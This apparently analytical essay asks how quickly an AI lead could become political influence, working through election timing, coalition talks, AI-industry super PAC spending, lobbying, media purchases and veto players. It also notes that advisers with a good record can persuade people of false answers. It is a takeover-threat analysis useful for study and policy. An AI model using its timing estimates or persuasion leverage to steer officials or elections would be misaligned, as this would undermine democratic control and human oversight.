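An AI might still win trust on questions that experts can't check by using a good record on questions that they can. In the first of Jones and colleagues' experiments, advisers that had answered four out of four questions correctly could then persuade people of a false answer to a fifth. But all five questions were of the same general kind. Nobody has tested whether people who trust an AI's mathematics will also trust its opinion of their colleagues.

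### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies argued in public about how far people should trust AI. Axios reported in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026) that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, publicly supported keeping humans in charge, though neither named Anthropic. Anthropic responded that it trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight.

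Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). Axios stood by its report. All three executives had good commercial reasons to side with human control. Labow reports that about eight in ten Americans want the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control. A politician who openly let an AI decide would have to answer to the same public, so an AI is more likely to gain influence by advising leaders privately than by being formally given power.

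Amodei distinguished between an AI that governs society and one that completes a task, such as driving a car. This distinction is harder to make inside a government. Summarising forty pages for a minister is a task, but if she has only ten minutes to prepare for a meeting, the summary may be all she knows about the subject when she decides.

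## How long do elections and terms of office delay a change of power?

A voter who takes an AI's advice on whom to support can act on it only on polling day, and the winner may not take office until weeks or months later. These delays vary a lot between countries and offices. If someone's AI lead lasts a few months, it is largely luck whether an election falls within that time.

### Fixed, staggered and flexible terms

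With fixed terms, the law sets election dates years ahead. In the United States, the president serves four years, House members two and senators six. Senate terms are staggered, so voters elect about a third of the Senate every two years. A movement that started with no senators and won every seat on the ballot would hold about 33 of the 100 seats, and would need another election two years later to get a majority.

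In most parliamentary systems, the law sets a maximum term, often four or five years, but the government or parliament can call an election earlier. *Voter Reactions to Incumbent Opportunism*, by Schleiter and Tavits, reports that 30 of 39 parliamentary constitutions in advanced democracies since the Second World War gave the government some control over the election date.

For fixed terms, a simple rule gives the likely wait. Suppose that a lead of length L begins at a random point in a term of length T. The next election is equally likely to come at any time between now and T months from now, so if L is shorter than T,

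chance of an election during the lead = L ÷ T

average wait = T ÷ 2.

For a six-month lead, this gives:

| Office | Term | Chance of an election during the lead | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| US House of Representatives | 24 months | 25% | 12 months |
| US presidency | 48 months | 12.5% | 24 months |
| French presidency | 60 months | 10% | 30 months |
| Any one US Senate seat | 72 months | 8.3% | 36 months |

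The rule is too generous to anyone who wants the winner in office before the lead ends. The lead then has to cover the handover after the vote (H) and any preparation needed before it (P), which changes the formula to

chance = (L − P − H) ÷ T,

or zero if P and H together are longer than the lead. A new US president takes office about 2.4 months after the election. Even with no preparation, because the candidate is already running and needs only a late push, the chance falls from 12.5 per cent to (6 − 2.4) ÷ 48, or 7.5 per cent.

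### The American calendar from December 2026

The election dates are known, so estimating the delay for a lead that begins now doesn't require probabilities. Americans voted in the midterm elections on 3 November 2026. The next federal general election is on 7 November 2028, 23 months away, and the next president takes office on 20 January 2029. A six-month lead that began in December 2026 would end in June 2027, 17 months before the vote. A six-month lead would have to begin after early May 2028 to still be running on election day. A few states elect governors in 2027, and special elections will fill vacant seats in Congress, but these matter nationally only if the majority is very thin.

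Candidates have to commit much earlier. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the Democrats' presidential primary calendar starts with South Carolina on 22 January 2028. New Hampshire could try to vote sooner, because state law requires it to hold the country's first primary, according to Axios' *Dem panel taps S. Carolina for first 2028 primary* (2026). The Republicans had not yet set their dates when PBS's *Democrats select South Carolina for their first 2028 presidential nominating contest* reported that they would probably start with Iowa and New Hampshire.

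New Hampshire's filing deadline for the 2024 presidential primary was in late October 2023, a year before the general election. If the states keep to similar timetables, anyone who wants to be president in 2029 has until about the autumn of 2027 to enter the early contests. Candidates also need to show support before then. In January 2027, the Democrats will announce the criteria for their first two debates, and these will include polling and grassroots fundraising, according to Frontloading HQ.

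Almost exactly a year passes between the South Carolina primary and the inauguration, so no outsider could go through the whole process within a six-month AI lead, however persuasive the AI. Whoever holds the lead could still help a candidate in early 2027, when campaigns are hiring staff and choosing policies. But the candidate would have to keep winning for more than a year after rival campaigns had equally good AI. Any voters the AI had persuaded in conversation would mostly have returned to their earlier views by then, since the effect of a conversation fades within months.

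Parties can move faster when they have to. Joe Biden withdrew from the presidential race on 21 July 2024, and Kamala Harris had the Democratic nomination 15 days later. But she was already vice-president and took over a campaign with staff, offices and money, so an unknown candidate could hardly have won the nomination that quickly.

### From the vote to a working government

The length of a US presidential handover is fixed, but in parliamentary systems it depends on how long the parties take to agree. After the 2010 British election, a coalition took office in five days. Austria took about two months in 2013 and Sweden took 134 days in 2018, but Aaskoven and Martin (2023) point out that both countries ended up with the same governing parties as before.

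The broadest comparison, *The Duration of Caretaker Periods and the Formation of Parliamentary Governments* (Bromo, 2026), covers 34 parliamentary democracies from 1945 to 2020. A caretaker period starts when the prime minister resigns, the head of state dissolves parliament or an election takes place, whichever comes first. It ends when a government that parliament can both support and dismiss is in place. The 917 periods lasted 60 days on average, but the average depends heavily on how they began.

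| How the caretaker period began | Average length |
|---|---|
| The prime minister resigned and no election followed | 15 days |
| A regular election, with no earlier resignation or dissolution | 54 days |
| Parliament was dissolved and an election followed | 98 days |
| The prime minister resigned, then came dissolution and an election | 153 days |

The last two figures include the election campaign, so 54 days is the best guide to the delay after a vote. That is a little shorter than the American presidential handover. Talks take longer when parliament has more parties or the parties are further apart politically. Other things being equal, caretaker periods last about 47 per cent longer in countries where a new government must win a vote in parliament after its appointment.

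Belgium holds the record for the longest wait for a new government after an election. It voted on 13 June 2010, and no party won more than a fifth of the seats. The new government was sworn in 541 days later, on 6 December 2011. Bromo counts 593 days, from the previous government's resignation before the election to the new government's confidence vote. An AI lead of a year and a half that began on polling day would have had only a week left when the new government took office.

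Belgium still had a government during those months. Yves Leterme's outgoing cabinet sent aircraft to the war in Libya and bought the Belgian arm of Dexia, a failing bank. Caretaker governments are supposed to handle only routine business, but Bromo notes that this limit is mostly a convention and that constitutions contain little about it. An adviser with influence over caretaker ministers might therefore achieve quite a lot, especially in an emergency.

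Coalition talks are also a chance to influence policy. The Loop's *Are parties wasting time negotiating coalition deals* argues that longer talks tend to produce longer agreements, which settle disputes in advance and leave parties more time in office to enact policy. A company that got its preferred policies into such an agreement while it held an AI lead could benefit for the rest of the term, if the coalition survived.

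### Early elections, resignations and recalls

Early elections are common in Europe. Schleiter and Tavits, in *The Electoral Benefits of Opportunistic Election Timing*, classified 318 parliamentary elections in 27 countries between 1945 and 2013. Of these, 186 took place on schedule and 132, about two in five, came early. Governments called only 44, about one in seven of all the elections, early to take advantage of good conditions, such as a strong economy or a divided opposition. The other 88 early elections followed a government's failure, for example when a coalition partner left or parliament withdrew its confidence.

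Prime ministers who called an election at a good moment kept their jobs 75 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent after regular elections. Much of that gap could arise because popular leaders are more likely to call early elections. To separate the effect of timing from that of popularity, Schleiter and Tavits used differences in how much power constitutions give prime ministers over the election date, which don't depend on how popular a particular leader is. They still found that good timing raised the vote share of the prime minister's party by as much as five percentage points. British voters in their later surveys disliked the tactic but cared more about the economy.

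A persuasive AI would be particularly useful to a prime minister who can call an early election. The government could call the vote while the AI was well ahead and hold it before the effect on voters wore off. An opposition party with the same AI would have to wait for the election or try to bring the government down.

An election can take place soon after it is called. Serbia's president dissolved parliament on 9 September 2026 and called an election for 25 October, 46 days later, though the next one was not due until December 2027, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Serbia to go to polls on Oct 25 for snap elections*. But he did so after nearly two years of protests.

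Power can change hands even faster without an election. In Britain, Liz Truss announced her resignation on 20 October 2022, and Rishi Sunak, a former chancellor who had come second in the previous leadership contest, replaced her five days later. Bromo's data include 374 resignations that led to a new government without an election. If all 34 countries had been democracies for the full 75 years, that would be one per country about every seven years, or a 7 per cent chance in any six months. The real rate is somewhat higher because several of them became democracies later. But some of these resignations changed little, since the same prime minister can resign and come straight back.

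Presidents are harder to remove. Since 1789, eight US presidents have died in office and one has resigned, and each time the vice-president took over at once. At that rate, the chance of a president leaving early in a given six months is about 2 per cent.

Some American states also let voters recall a governor before the term ends. In California in 2003, Arnold Schwarzenegger announced his candidacy on 6 August, won the recall election on 7 October and took office on 17 November, a little over three months after he entered the race. However, opponents of the sitting governor, Gray Davis, had been collecting signatures since the spring, and Schwarzenegger was already world-famous. Davis was only the second US governor to lose a recall vote, after one in North Dakota in 1921. Presidents and members of Congress cannot be recalled.

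### Macron, Zelensky and Georgescu

Emmanuel Macron and Volodymyr Zelensky each won a presidency without having held elected office before. Their careers suggest that a newcomer can rise quickly when an election is near.

Macron founded his movement, En Marche, in April 2016, declared his candidacy that November and became president of France on 14 May 2017. He took office 13 months after founding the movement and just under six months after declaring his candidacy. He had already been an adviser to the previous president and then economy minister for two years, so he knew officials, donors and journalists. He was also lucky that the president he had served decided not to run again, and that the conservative favourite, François Fillon, lost his lead after a newspaper reported that he had paid his wife from public funds for work she might not have done. Macron's party then won a majority in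 the parliamentary election in June.

Zelensky moved faster. He announced his candidacy on television on 31 December 2018, won the run-off with 73 per cent of the vote on 21 April 2019 and took office on 20 May, 140 days after his announcement. That would fit within a six-month lead. But Ukrainians had known him for years as a comedian, and since 2015 he had starred in a series about a schoolteacher who becomes president. A party named after the series had been registered in 2018. He also had a production company and a loyal team, and a large television channel broadcast his shows.

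A six-month lead could cover a rise as fast as Zelensky's only if it began at the right point in the electoral cycle. His rise, from announcement to office, took about 42 days less than six months, and Ukraine's presidential term is five years, so a lead that began at a random moment would have about a 2 per cent chance of covering all of it. Zelensky also started with no party in parliament. He called an early election, which his party won in July, but the new parliament did not meet until the end of August, eight months after his announcement.

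Macron and Zelensky are famous because they succeeded, but many newcomers with money or a following fail. These two cases are therefore better evidence of how fast a newcomer can rise than of how often one does.

Călin Georgescu's surge in Romania was the most sudden. He ran for president as an independent and polled in single figures for most of the campaign, but came first in the opening round on 24 November 2024 with about 23 per cent of the vote. Romanian intelligence documents described a co-ordinated campaign for him on TikTok, where he had a large audience. A nationalist party had earlier suggested him for prime minister, so he was not a complete newcomer.

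The Constitutional Court validated the result, then annulled the whole election (Mediafax, 2026). It did so on 6 December, 12 days after the first round, when run-off voting had already begun abroad (Háromszék, *Két év ködben, avagy az államfő adóssága*, 2026). The authorities barred Georgescu from the rerun, which Nicușor Dan, the mayor of Bucharest, won in May 2025.

It is hard to judge how much the TikTok campaign contributed to the surge, because many Romanians were angry with the established parties anyway. A political scientist interviewed in Ungureanu's *Ce am văzut la anularea alegerilor a fost disperarea instituțiilor statului* (2026) said it was still unclear what state bodies had known about the campaign before the vote. The reasons for the annulment are also still disputed. In late November 2026, President Dan said that the court had not based its decision directly on Russian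 interference, but that this did not rule out a Russian attempt to manipulate the election (ACTMedia, *Decision to annul elections was not based directly on Russian interference*, 2026).

For someone with a short AI lead, the annulment matters at least as much as the surge. It delayed the run-off by more than five months, from 8 December to 18 May. That would have used up most of a six-month lead, even if Georgescu had been allowed to stand again. A persuasion campaign that changes an election within weeks may also look suspicious enough for a court or an election authority to step in.

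### Officials who are already in office

The strongest objection to this arithmetic is that an AI, or the company that owns it, can try to influence the people already in office instead of replacing them. The US president elected in 2024 still has more than two years to serve. Someone who gained his trust in January 2027 would have two years to use it without waiting for an election. A long fixed term then helps the persuader, because voters can't remove the official soon after finding out about the influence.

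This seems right, and it makes the 23 months until the next federal election much less important than they look. But a company that takes this route has to work with the officials already in office, along with their opinions, allies and advisers. If the most important official dislikes the company or distrusts AI, the company can either try to influence the people around that official or wait.

The next election also affects what officials are willing to do. A senator who has to face voters in 2028 may refuse an unpopular request in 2027, even from an adviser she trusts. Public opinion also has some influence between elections, because politicians worry about the next one and read polls. A shift of a few points might change a nervous legislator's vote within weeks, if it lasted long enough for her to believe it would hold until polling day.

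### An election somewhere else

An actor that works in many countries can also look for an election instead of waiting for one. If n countries each have four-year terms and unrelated election dates, the chance that at least one votes during a six-month lead is

1 − (1 − 6/48)ⁿ.

If countries hold elections every four years on unrelated dates, the chance of at least one election in a given six months is 12.5 per cent for one country, 74 per cent for ten and 93 per cent for twenty. Early elections and resignations raise the chances further. Bromo's 917 caretaker periods average about six every six months across the 34 countries. For an AI lead that began in December 2026, the most important known date is probably the French presidential election, due in April 2027.

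An actor can therefore find an election easily but will have more trouble preparing for it. Each country has its own parties, languages, filing deadlines and rules against foreign interference, and the French candidates have been preparing for years. Offering help to politicians who are already close to winning might work better, as long as they want the help and their rivals don't expose the arrangement.

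The actor also needs a country whose government can give it something useful. A small country may be enough. The Netherlands, for example, controls exports by ASML, the only company that makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips. But forming a Dutch government after an election can take months. It took 299 days after the election of March 2021, so a six-month lead that began on polling day would have ended almost four months before the new ministers took office.

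## How quickly can AI wealth buy political influence?

A company that can't wait for the right election can try to buy influence by funding campaign advertising, hiring lobbyists to persuade officials already in office, or buying the media that voters follow. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) values OpenAI and Anthropic at close to $1 trillion each. It counts over $180 million that AI developers, executives and investors gave to political groups ahead of the 2026 midterm elections, which is about 0.01% of the two companies' combined value. A company can't spend its valuation like cash, but the leading AI companies are unlikely to run short of money for politics.

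### From launch to the first votes

Most of the AI industry's election money went through super PACs, US committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not donate to candidates or coordinate with them. The largest network, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Moore (2025), in *AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook*, reported that the network aimed to defeat candidates who wanted stricter regulation. It favours light rules and a single national law that would override state AI laws.

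A rival network, Public First, started a few months later and supports stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave Public First's non-profit arm $20 million on condition that the money went to educating the public about AI policy and not to elections, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave the network $1 million.

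Leading the Future and its affiliates raised $125 million in only six months, from July to December 2025, according to NOTUS (2026), a Washington news site. They began 2026 with $70 million in hand and had so far entered only two congressional races, because voting had not started.

| Event | Date | Months after Leading the Future's launch |
|---|---|---|
| First congressional primaries | March 2026 | 6 |
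| New York 12th district primary | June 2026 | 10 |
| Midterm elections | November 2026 | 14 |
| New Congress meets | January 2027 | 16 |

A six-month AI lead that began on the day of the launch would have ended a few days before the first primaries.

The early advertisements said little about AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that a Leading the Future affiliate spent about $372,000 in Texas on an advertisement that called Chris Gober a "Trump conservative" and mentioned technology only as a way to "defeat China". Gober won the nomination. Leading the Future's network told Fox News that its successes in Texas, North Carolina and Illinois had let it expand into more races, but Fortune (2026) called the technology groups' results in the Illinois House primaries mixed.

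By July, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed had won their primaries, one had lost, and two had not yet faced voters, according to CNBC. Public First had backed candidates in 11 races and lost only one, which was by far the most expensive.

### The New York 12th district

Alex Bores, a New York state assembly member, co-wrote the RAISE Act, one of the first state laws on AI safety. When he ran for Congress in Manhattan, the Leading the Future network opposed him and the Public First network supported him. Together they spent $21.3 million on those efforts, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, an analysis for The Intercept (Sledge, 2026). *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives a higher total, apparently because it includes other super PACs that favour AI safety.

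Bores lost to Micah Lasher, whom neither side had backed. In his victory speech, Lasher told the two big AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you", and promised to pursue much the same AI regulation as Bores, whom Leading the Future had opposed.

The money may not have decided even that much. Lasher was already the favourite and had $10 million in support from Michael Bloomberg, a former mayor of New York. Rich donors funded both sides, so their advertising may largely have cancelled out.

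### Safe seats and close races

After New York, the AI groups became much more cautious. Sledge found that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections by late October. Observers he interviewed thought the groups had realised how much the public disliked AI.

The writer Molly White (2026), in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, counted the AI money separately from that of the cryptocurrency industry, which spent more than twice as much:

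| Super PAC spending up to 3 November 2026 | AI | Crypto |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $79.0 million | $170.5 million |
| House and Senate seats | 68 | 100 |
| Spending that helped Democrats | $50.2 million | $45.0 million |
| Spending that helped Republicans | $28.8 million | $125.5 million |

Many of these seats were never in doubt. White thinks the groups back likely winners to reward loyalty and improve their win rates. A spokesman for Fairshake, the largest crypto network, said it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, about 92 per cent. According to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), its candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites and 10 of the 18 competitive races. Tossing a coin would give nine wins on average in the competitive races, so this record is no evidence that the money helped.

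The AI groups also lost their biggest bet on a competitive general election. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) lists Republicans in Maine, Michigan, Iowa and Kansas among the other Senate candidates who lost despite AI money. The safety side did better in Colorado's 8th district, where Public First's network spent $600,000 against a Republican incumbent who lost.

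Leading the Future described its purpose as long-term. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that in July, when the group still had $31.5 million, a spokesman said it was building a "deep bench of pro-innovation champions". On that view, a grateful member in a safe seat is valuable because she will probably be in Congress for years. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". White agrees that most of the money in close races backed losers, but points out that the industry is split, so a win for Public First is hardly a win for Leading the Future.

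Neither reading shows whether the money worked. Most of the AI groups' losing candidates were Republicans, who had their worst election in decades, and they might have lost by more without the advertising. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) pooled 49 field experiments and put the average effect of advertising and contact on general-election votes at about zero. It found that campaigns could persuade more people in primaries, where voters can't simply choose their usual party. This may help explain why the AI groups looked stronger in the spring than in the autumn.

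Anger over data centres made campaigning harder for candidates backed by AI money. Campaign Legal Center cites a Gallup poll in which 70 per cent of Americans opposed building an AI data centre in their area. Stan reports that voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on election day. Yet Rogelberg cites research from earlier in 2026 in which AI ranked only 29th in importance among 39 issues. People can vote against a local data centre and still choose a senator because of prices or the president. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits the anger with helping Democrats in key races, but nobody has measured how much it helped.

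### Moving legislators by fear

Election results may also be the wrong test of a super PAC, because it can influence legislators it never targets. A senator who has seen a colleague lose after $40 million of attack advertisements may change her vote to avoid the same treatment. This deterrence can work long before polling day. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that super PAC strategies are partly about "sending a signal to other politicians".

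A simple model shows what the threat depends on. A legislator who cares only about re-election gives way to the industry if

q × d > g,

where q is how much a vote against the industry raises the chance of an attack, d is how far an attack would cut her chance of re-election, and g is how much the same vote would improve it by pleasing her constituents. Suppose, as an invented example, that q is 0.3, d is 10 percentage points and g is 2. The threat costs her 3 points on average, so she gives way. If she comes to think that an attack would cost her only 4 points, the threat is worth 1.2 points and she votes against the industry.

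The super PAC pays nothing when the threat works. It does need her to believe it, and that usually takes a victory.

Fairshake's history gives an idea of the timing. It announced its launch in December 2023 with about $78 million. In the California Senate primary of March 2024, it spent roughly $10 million against Katie Porter, a critic of the crypto industry, who lost. In May, 71 House Democrats voted for a bill the industry wanted, but it died in the Senate. Crypto groups spent $40 million on that year's Ohio Senate race, and in November Sherrod Brown, the Democrat who chaired the Senate's banking committee, lost his seat. The first major crypto law, on stablecoins (digital coins tied to a currency such as the dollar), followed in July 2025.

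Fairshake may have affected votes in Congress within five months of its launch, but the law took 19 months. It is hard to know how much fear of Fairshake contributed to either. Porter was already behind in the polls, some Democrats liked the bills, and the president elected in 2024 supported the industry. A second, broader crypto bill was still stuck in 2026, when White wrote in *Issue 107* that it might be dead.

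The threat then became much weaker. Crypto groups spent $64 million to keep Brown from returning to the Senate in 2026, and he won. Fairshake lost three of its four competitive general elections, and about half of the $154.5 million it spent across the whole cycle supported losing candidates. White argues that Fairshake's leverage depends on lawmakers' fear, and that they now have less reason to be afraid. In the model, this means d has fallen. For AI companies, g has probably risen too, because more voters now reward politicians who stand up to them.

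The AI groups may have had one early success of this sort. In December 2025, less than four months after Leading the Future launched, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act, whose reporting rules and penalties she had gotten legislators to weaken. Leading the Future then supported the law while still opposing Bores. But the super PAC may have made little difference, because companies had also been lobbying Hochul directly, and CNBC notes that the changes brought New York's law closer to California's existing one.

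### Lobbying officials who are already in office

Companies can lobby without waiting for an election, and lobbying is cheaper than campaigning. OpenAI reported spending $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023, $1.76 million in 2024 and about $3 million in 2025, the last full year of disclosures. Anthropic also reported about $3 million for 2025. Meta, which has many other interests in Washington, spent about $26 million. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together spent less on federal lobbying than the two super PAC networks spent on one primary in Manhattan.

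Money can make it easier to meet senior congressional officials. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) reports an experiment in which a political group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. Only some offices, chosen at random, were told that the attendees were donors. Senior officials in those offices made themselves available three to four times as often as those in the other offices.

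A company can also hire someone who already has the contacts. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) found that lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator lost 24 per cent of their revenue when that senator left office. Their clients had evidently been paying for the connection. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI hired Dan Driscoll, who had resigned as US Army secretary two months earlier. An appointment like that can give a company, within weeks, relationships that would otherwise take years to build, which shortens one of the longest delays in gaining political influence.

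Changing a law takes far longer than getting a meeting. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) followed 98 issues that people lobbied on in Washington between 1999 and 2002. Policy had not changed on about 60 per cent of them after four years. The side with more money often failed, partly because most issues had well-funded groups on both sides.

Smaller favours can come sooner. *Lobbying and Taxes*, by Richter, Samphantharak and Timmons (2009), found that firms that spent more on lobbying in one year paid lower tax rates in the next. This is a correlation, and a firm might lobby more because it already expects a tax break. *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, by Kang (2016), estimated that lobbying barely changed the chance that an energy measure would pass, but that the measures were worth so much to firms that the average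 return was still over 130 per cent. Lobbying can be of little use to a company with only six months, even if it would be a very good investment for a more patient one.

Blocking a law is usually faster than passing one. California's SB 1047, a bill on the safety of advanced AI, passed the legislature at the end of August 2024. OpenAI had come out against it that month, while Anthropic had tentatively supported an amended version. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, so in the month after the legislature voted, its opponents had to persuade only one person. His stated reasons included a concern that the bill might stifle innovation.

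Republicans in Congress tried several times to override state AI laws and failed. In December 2025, about a year after AI companies and executives began donating heavily to his inauguration, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. Campaign Legal Center considers the donations an investment that brought clear "returns" in influence over policy. Trump already favoured light regulation, though, and the order could not strike down a state law by itself. Still, a friendly president gave the industry an order sooner than it could get a statute through Congress.

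### Buying an audience

Buying an existing media company can take only weeks. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, agreed to buy *The Washington Post* on 5 August 2013 and owned it by 1 October. Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter took longer. He revealed a large stake on 4 April 2022 and agreed to buy the company three weeks later, but he tried to withdraw in July, which delayed completion of the $44 billion deal until 27 October.

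A social media platform's new owner can change what users see from the first day. In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned US users of X, formerly Twitter, to an algorithmic or chronological feed. They report in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026) that seven weeks of the algorithmic feed made people who had previously used the chronological one more conservative on several current issues, but did not change which party they identified with. Seven weeks is well within a six-month lead, but changing some users' opinions gives an owner much less power than governing would.

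Musk entered government just under 27 months after the purchase, and six months and a week after endorsing Donald Trump on 13 July 2024. He spent $290 million on the election. A week after winning, Trump named him to lead the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a new body for cutting federal spending and staff, which began work on 20 January 2025. Musk's money and platform were only part of his appeal, because he was already the world's richest man, a celebrity and the owner of a rocket company the government relied on. He left DOGE at the end of May and fell out with Trump in public within days.

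Musk spent nearly twice as much on the 2026 midterms as he had in 2024, but got much less for it. *Jaw-Dropping Scale of Musk's Election Failure Revealed* (Porter, 2026) reports a total of $515 million. Of the 106 candidates he backed, 44 lost, including Ken Paxton, whose Senate campaign in Texas had received more help from Musk than any other. Musk said afterwards that he felt "pretty foolish". Since he owned X during both campaigns and spent more in the second, the weaker result suggests that his success in 2024 came more from joining the winning side than from making it win.

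Silvio Berlusconi is the best example of wealth quickly becoming political power. He announced on 26 January 1994 that he was entering politics. His new party, Forza Italia, won the most votes two months later, and he became prime minister on 10 May, 104 days after the announcement. But he had built or bought Italy's three main private television channels between 1980 and 1984. His advertising company had sales staff all over the country, and during 1993 its managers helped to set up the party and find candidates. A corruption scandal had also just destroyed the parties that had governed Italy for decades.

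The entertainment on Silvio Berlusconi's television channels may have helped him politically. *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2019) compared places that received the channels early in the 1980s with places that received them later. People with early access were more likely to vote for him in 1994, a decade later, and the difference lasted for five elections. That effect followed years of viewing, so someone who buys a television network today would not get it immediately.

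Berlusconi's first government lasted only until December, when a coalition partner abandoned it. Like Berlusconi, a leading AI company has spent years building an audience for something other than politics. But it has no party, and it can't count on a scandal to remove its opponents.

A buyer can also lose some of the audience it paid for. In October 2024 the *Post* dropped its planned endorsement of Kamala Harris on Bezos's orders, and about 250,000 people cancelled their subscriptions within days.

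### The cost of being noticed

Money could buy advertising, staff, political access and even a television network during a six-month lead. But the spending couldn't bring the midterms forward, didn't make voters like data centres, and gave the industry's opponents an issue to campaign on.

James Talarico, the Democrat who won the Texas Senate race, had not planned to campaign against Elon Musk, whom many Texans admired, but Musk spent more than $200 million trying to defeat him (Mesa 2026, *Elon Musk Wasted Nearly Half a Billion Dollars on Major Midterm Defeats*). Talarico told voters that the seat "doesn't belong to Elon Musk". Other winners attacked the industry as a whole. Sherrod Brown, for example, said on election night, "I do not work for data centers" (Hendrix 2026, *Democrats Target AI, Data Centers, Elon Musk and Big Tech*).

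Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported in June that the industry's fundraising had made AI a more visible issue for voters. In January, Brad Carson, a co-founder of Public First, had predicted trouble for Leading the Future because everyone has an opinion about AI. Few voters had strong views on stablecoins in 2024, which probably made Fairshake's first campaign much easier. By October 2026, even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was saying that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

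Alex Keena, a political scientist, thinks judging donors by whether their candidates win misses their main influence. In *He basically gets to steer a political party* (Rogelberg, 2026), he says that money mostly determines what a party talks about, so Musk could still shape the Republicans before 2028. That may be true of Musk, who is one party's largest donor, but it fits the AI groups less well. The AI issue that candidates talked about most in 2026 was the one the industry would least have wanted them to raise.

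A company could try to avoid a backlash by spending quietly. Non-profit groups can run issue advertisements without naming their donors, and the Texas advertisement for Gober hardly mentioned AI. But politicians fear a super PAC only if they know about it, and in a year like 2026 that publicity also gives them a reason to defy it.

The backlash also takes time. Democrats, who have promised to investigate Musk's companies and his time in government, take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, two years after he started work at DOGE and about 19 months after he left. An AI company that won a contract or a favorable executive order during a six-month lead might likewise keep it for a year or two before anyone with subpoena power asked how the company got it.

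## Who must agree before policy changes, and how long does agreement take?

Even with majorities in both houses of Congress, the Democrats won't be able to pass an AI law by themselves. Most bills need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, and the Democrats could hold as many as 56 of the 100 seats, according to a letter from Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026). The president can then veto the bill, and an override takes two-thirds of each house. So a company that had won over most of Congress could still fail to get its law.

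*Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis, 1995) defines a veto player as anyone who must agree before policy can change. Some veto players, such as a president or a second chamber, get their power from the constitution. Others, such as a small party that could bring down a coalition by leaving it, get it from politics. A veto player can also be a group that decides by majority.

### Three players on a line

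We can picture AI policy as a line from 0 (no regulation) to 10 (very strict regulation). Each veto player has an ideal point on the line and accepts a new policy only if it is closer to that point than the current policy is. A change can pass only if it falls within every player's acceptable range.

Suppose the status quo is 6 and the players' ideal policies are 2, 5 and 8. The player at 5 is one point away from the status quo, so it accepts anything between 4 and 6. The player at 2 would accept any of those policies too. But the player at 8 accepts only policies between 6 and 10, so no change can pass. Now suppose somebody persuades the player at 8 that 5.5 would be best.

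| Player's ideal | Accepts at first | Accepts after the third player changes its mind |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Between 0 and 6 | Between 0 and 6 |
| 5 | Between 4 and 6 | Between 4 and 6 |
| 8, later 5.5 | Between 6 and 10 | Between 5 and 6 |
| All three | Nothing | Between 5 and 6 |

The third player has changed its mind, so any policy between 5 and 6 can now pass. Persuading either of the other two to want 4 instead would have achieved nothing. Partly persuading the third player wouldn't have helped either. If its ideal had moved only from 8 to 6.5, it would have accepted policies between 6 and 7, which the other two reject.

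On a line like this, no change can pass while the status quo lies between the two most extreme players. An extra veto player at 4 would make no difference, because it lies between the players at 2 and 5. So the distance between veto players matters as well as their number. Tsebelis, in *Veto Players*, uses both to compare countries that look very different, such as the United States, with its president and two chambers, and Denmark, with one chamber and many parties.

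Ganghof and Schulze, in *Institutionen und Vetospieler*, point out that pure veto player theory assumes players have complete information and care only about policy. Such players would presumably find an acceptable deal and pass it at once. So the theory helps explain whether a policy can change, but it can't predict how many months that will take.

### One senator's agreement

In 2021 Democrats held half the seats in the US Senate, and the vice-president could break ties. Special budget rules let them pass their main spending bill without the usual 60 votes, but they needed the vote of every Democratic senator, including Joe Manchin, a conservative from West Virginia. The House passed the bill in November, and in December Manchin announced that he couldn't support it. On 27 July 2022 he agreed to a much smaller version. President Biden signed it 20 days later.

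Once Manchin agreed, the rest of the process took less than three weeks. Winning over millions more voters in states that already had loyal Democratic senators would not have sped it up. One person's agreement was enough here, while shifting an electorate of 100 million by one point on an issue takes about 8 million AI conversations, by the earlier estimate.

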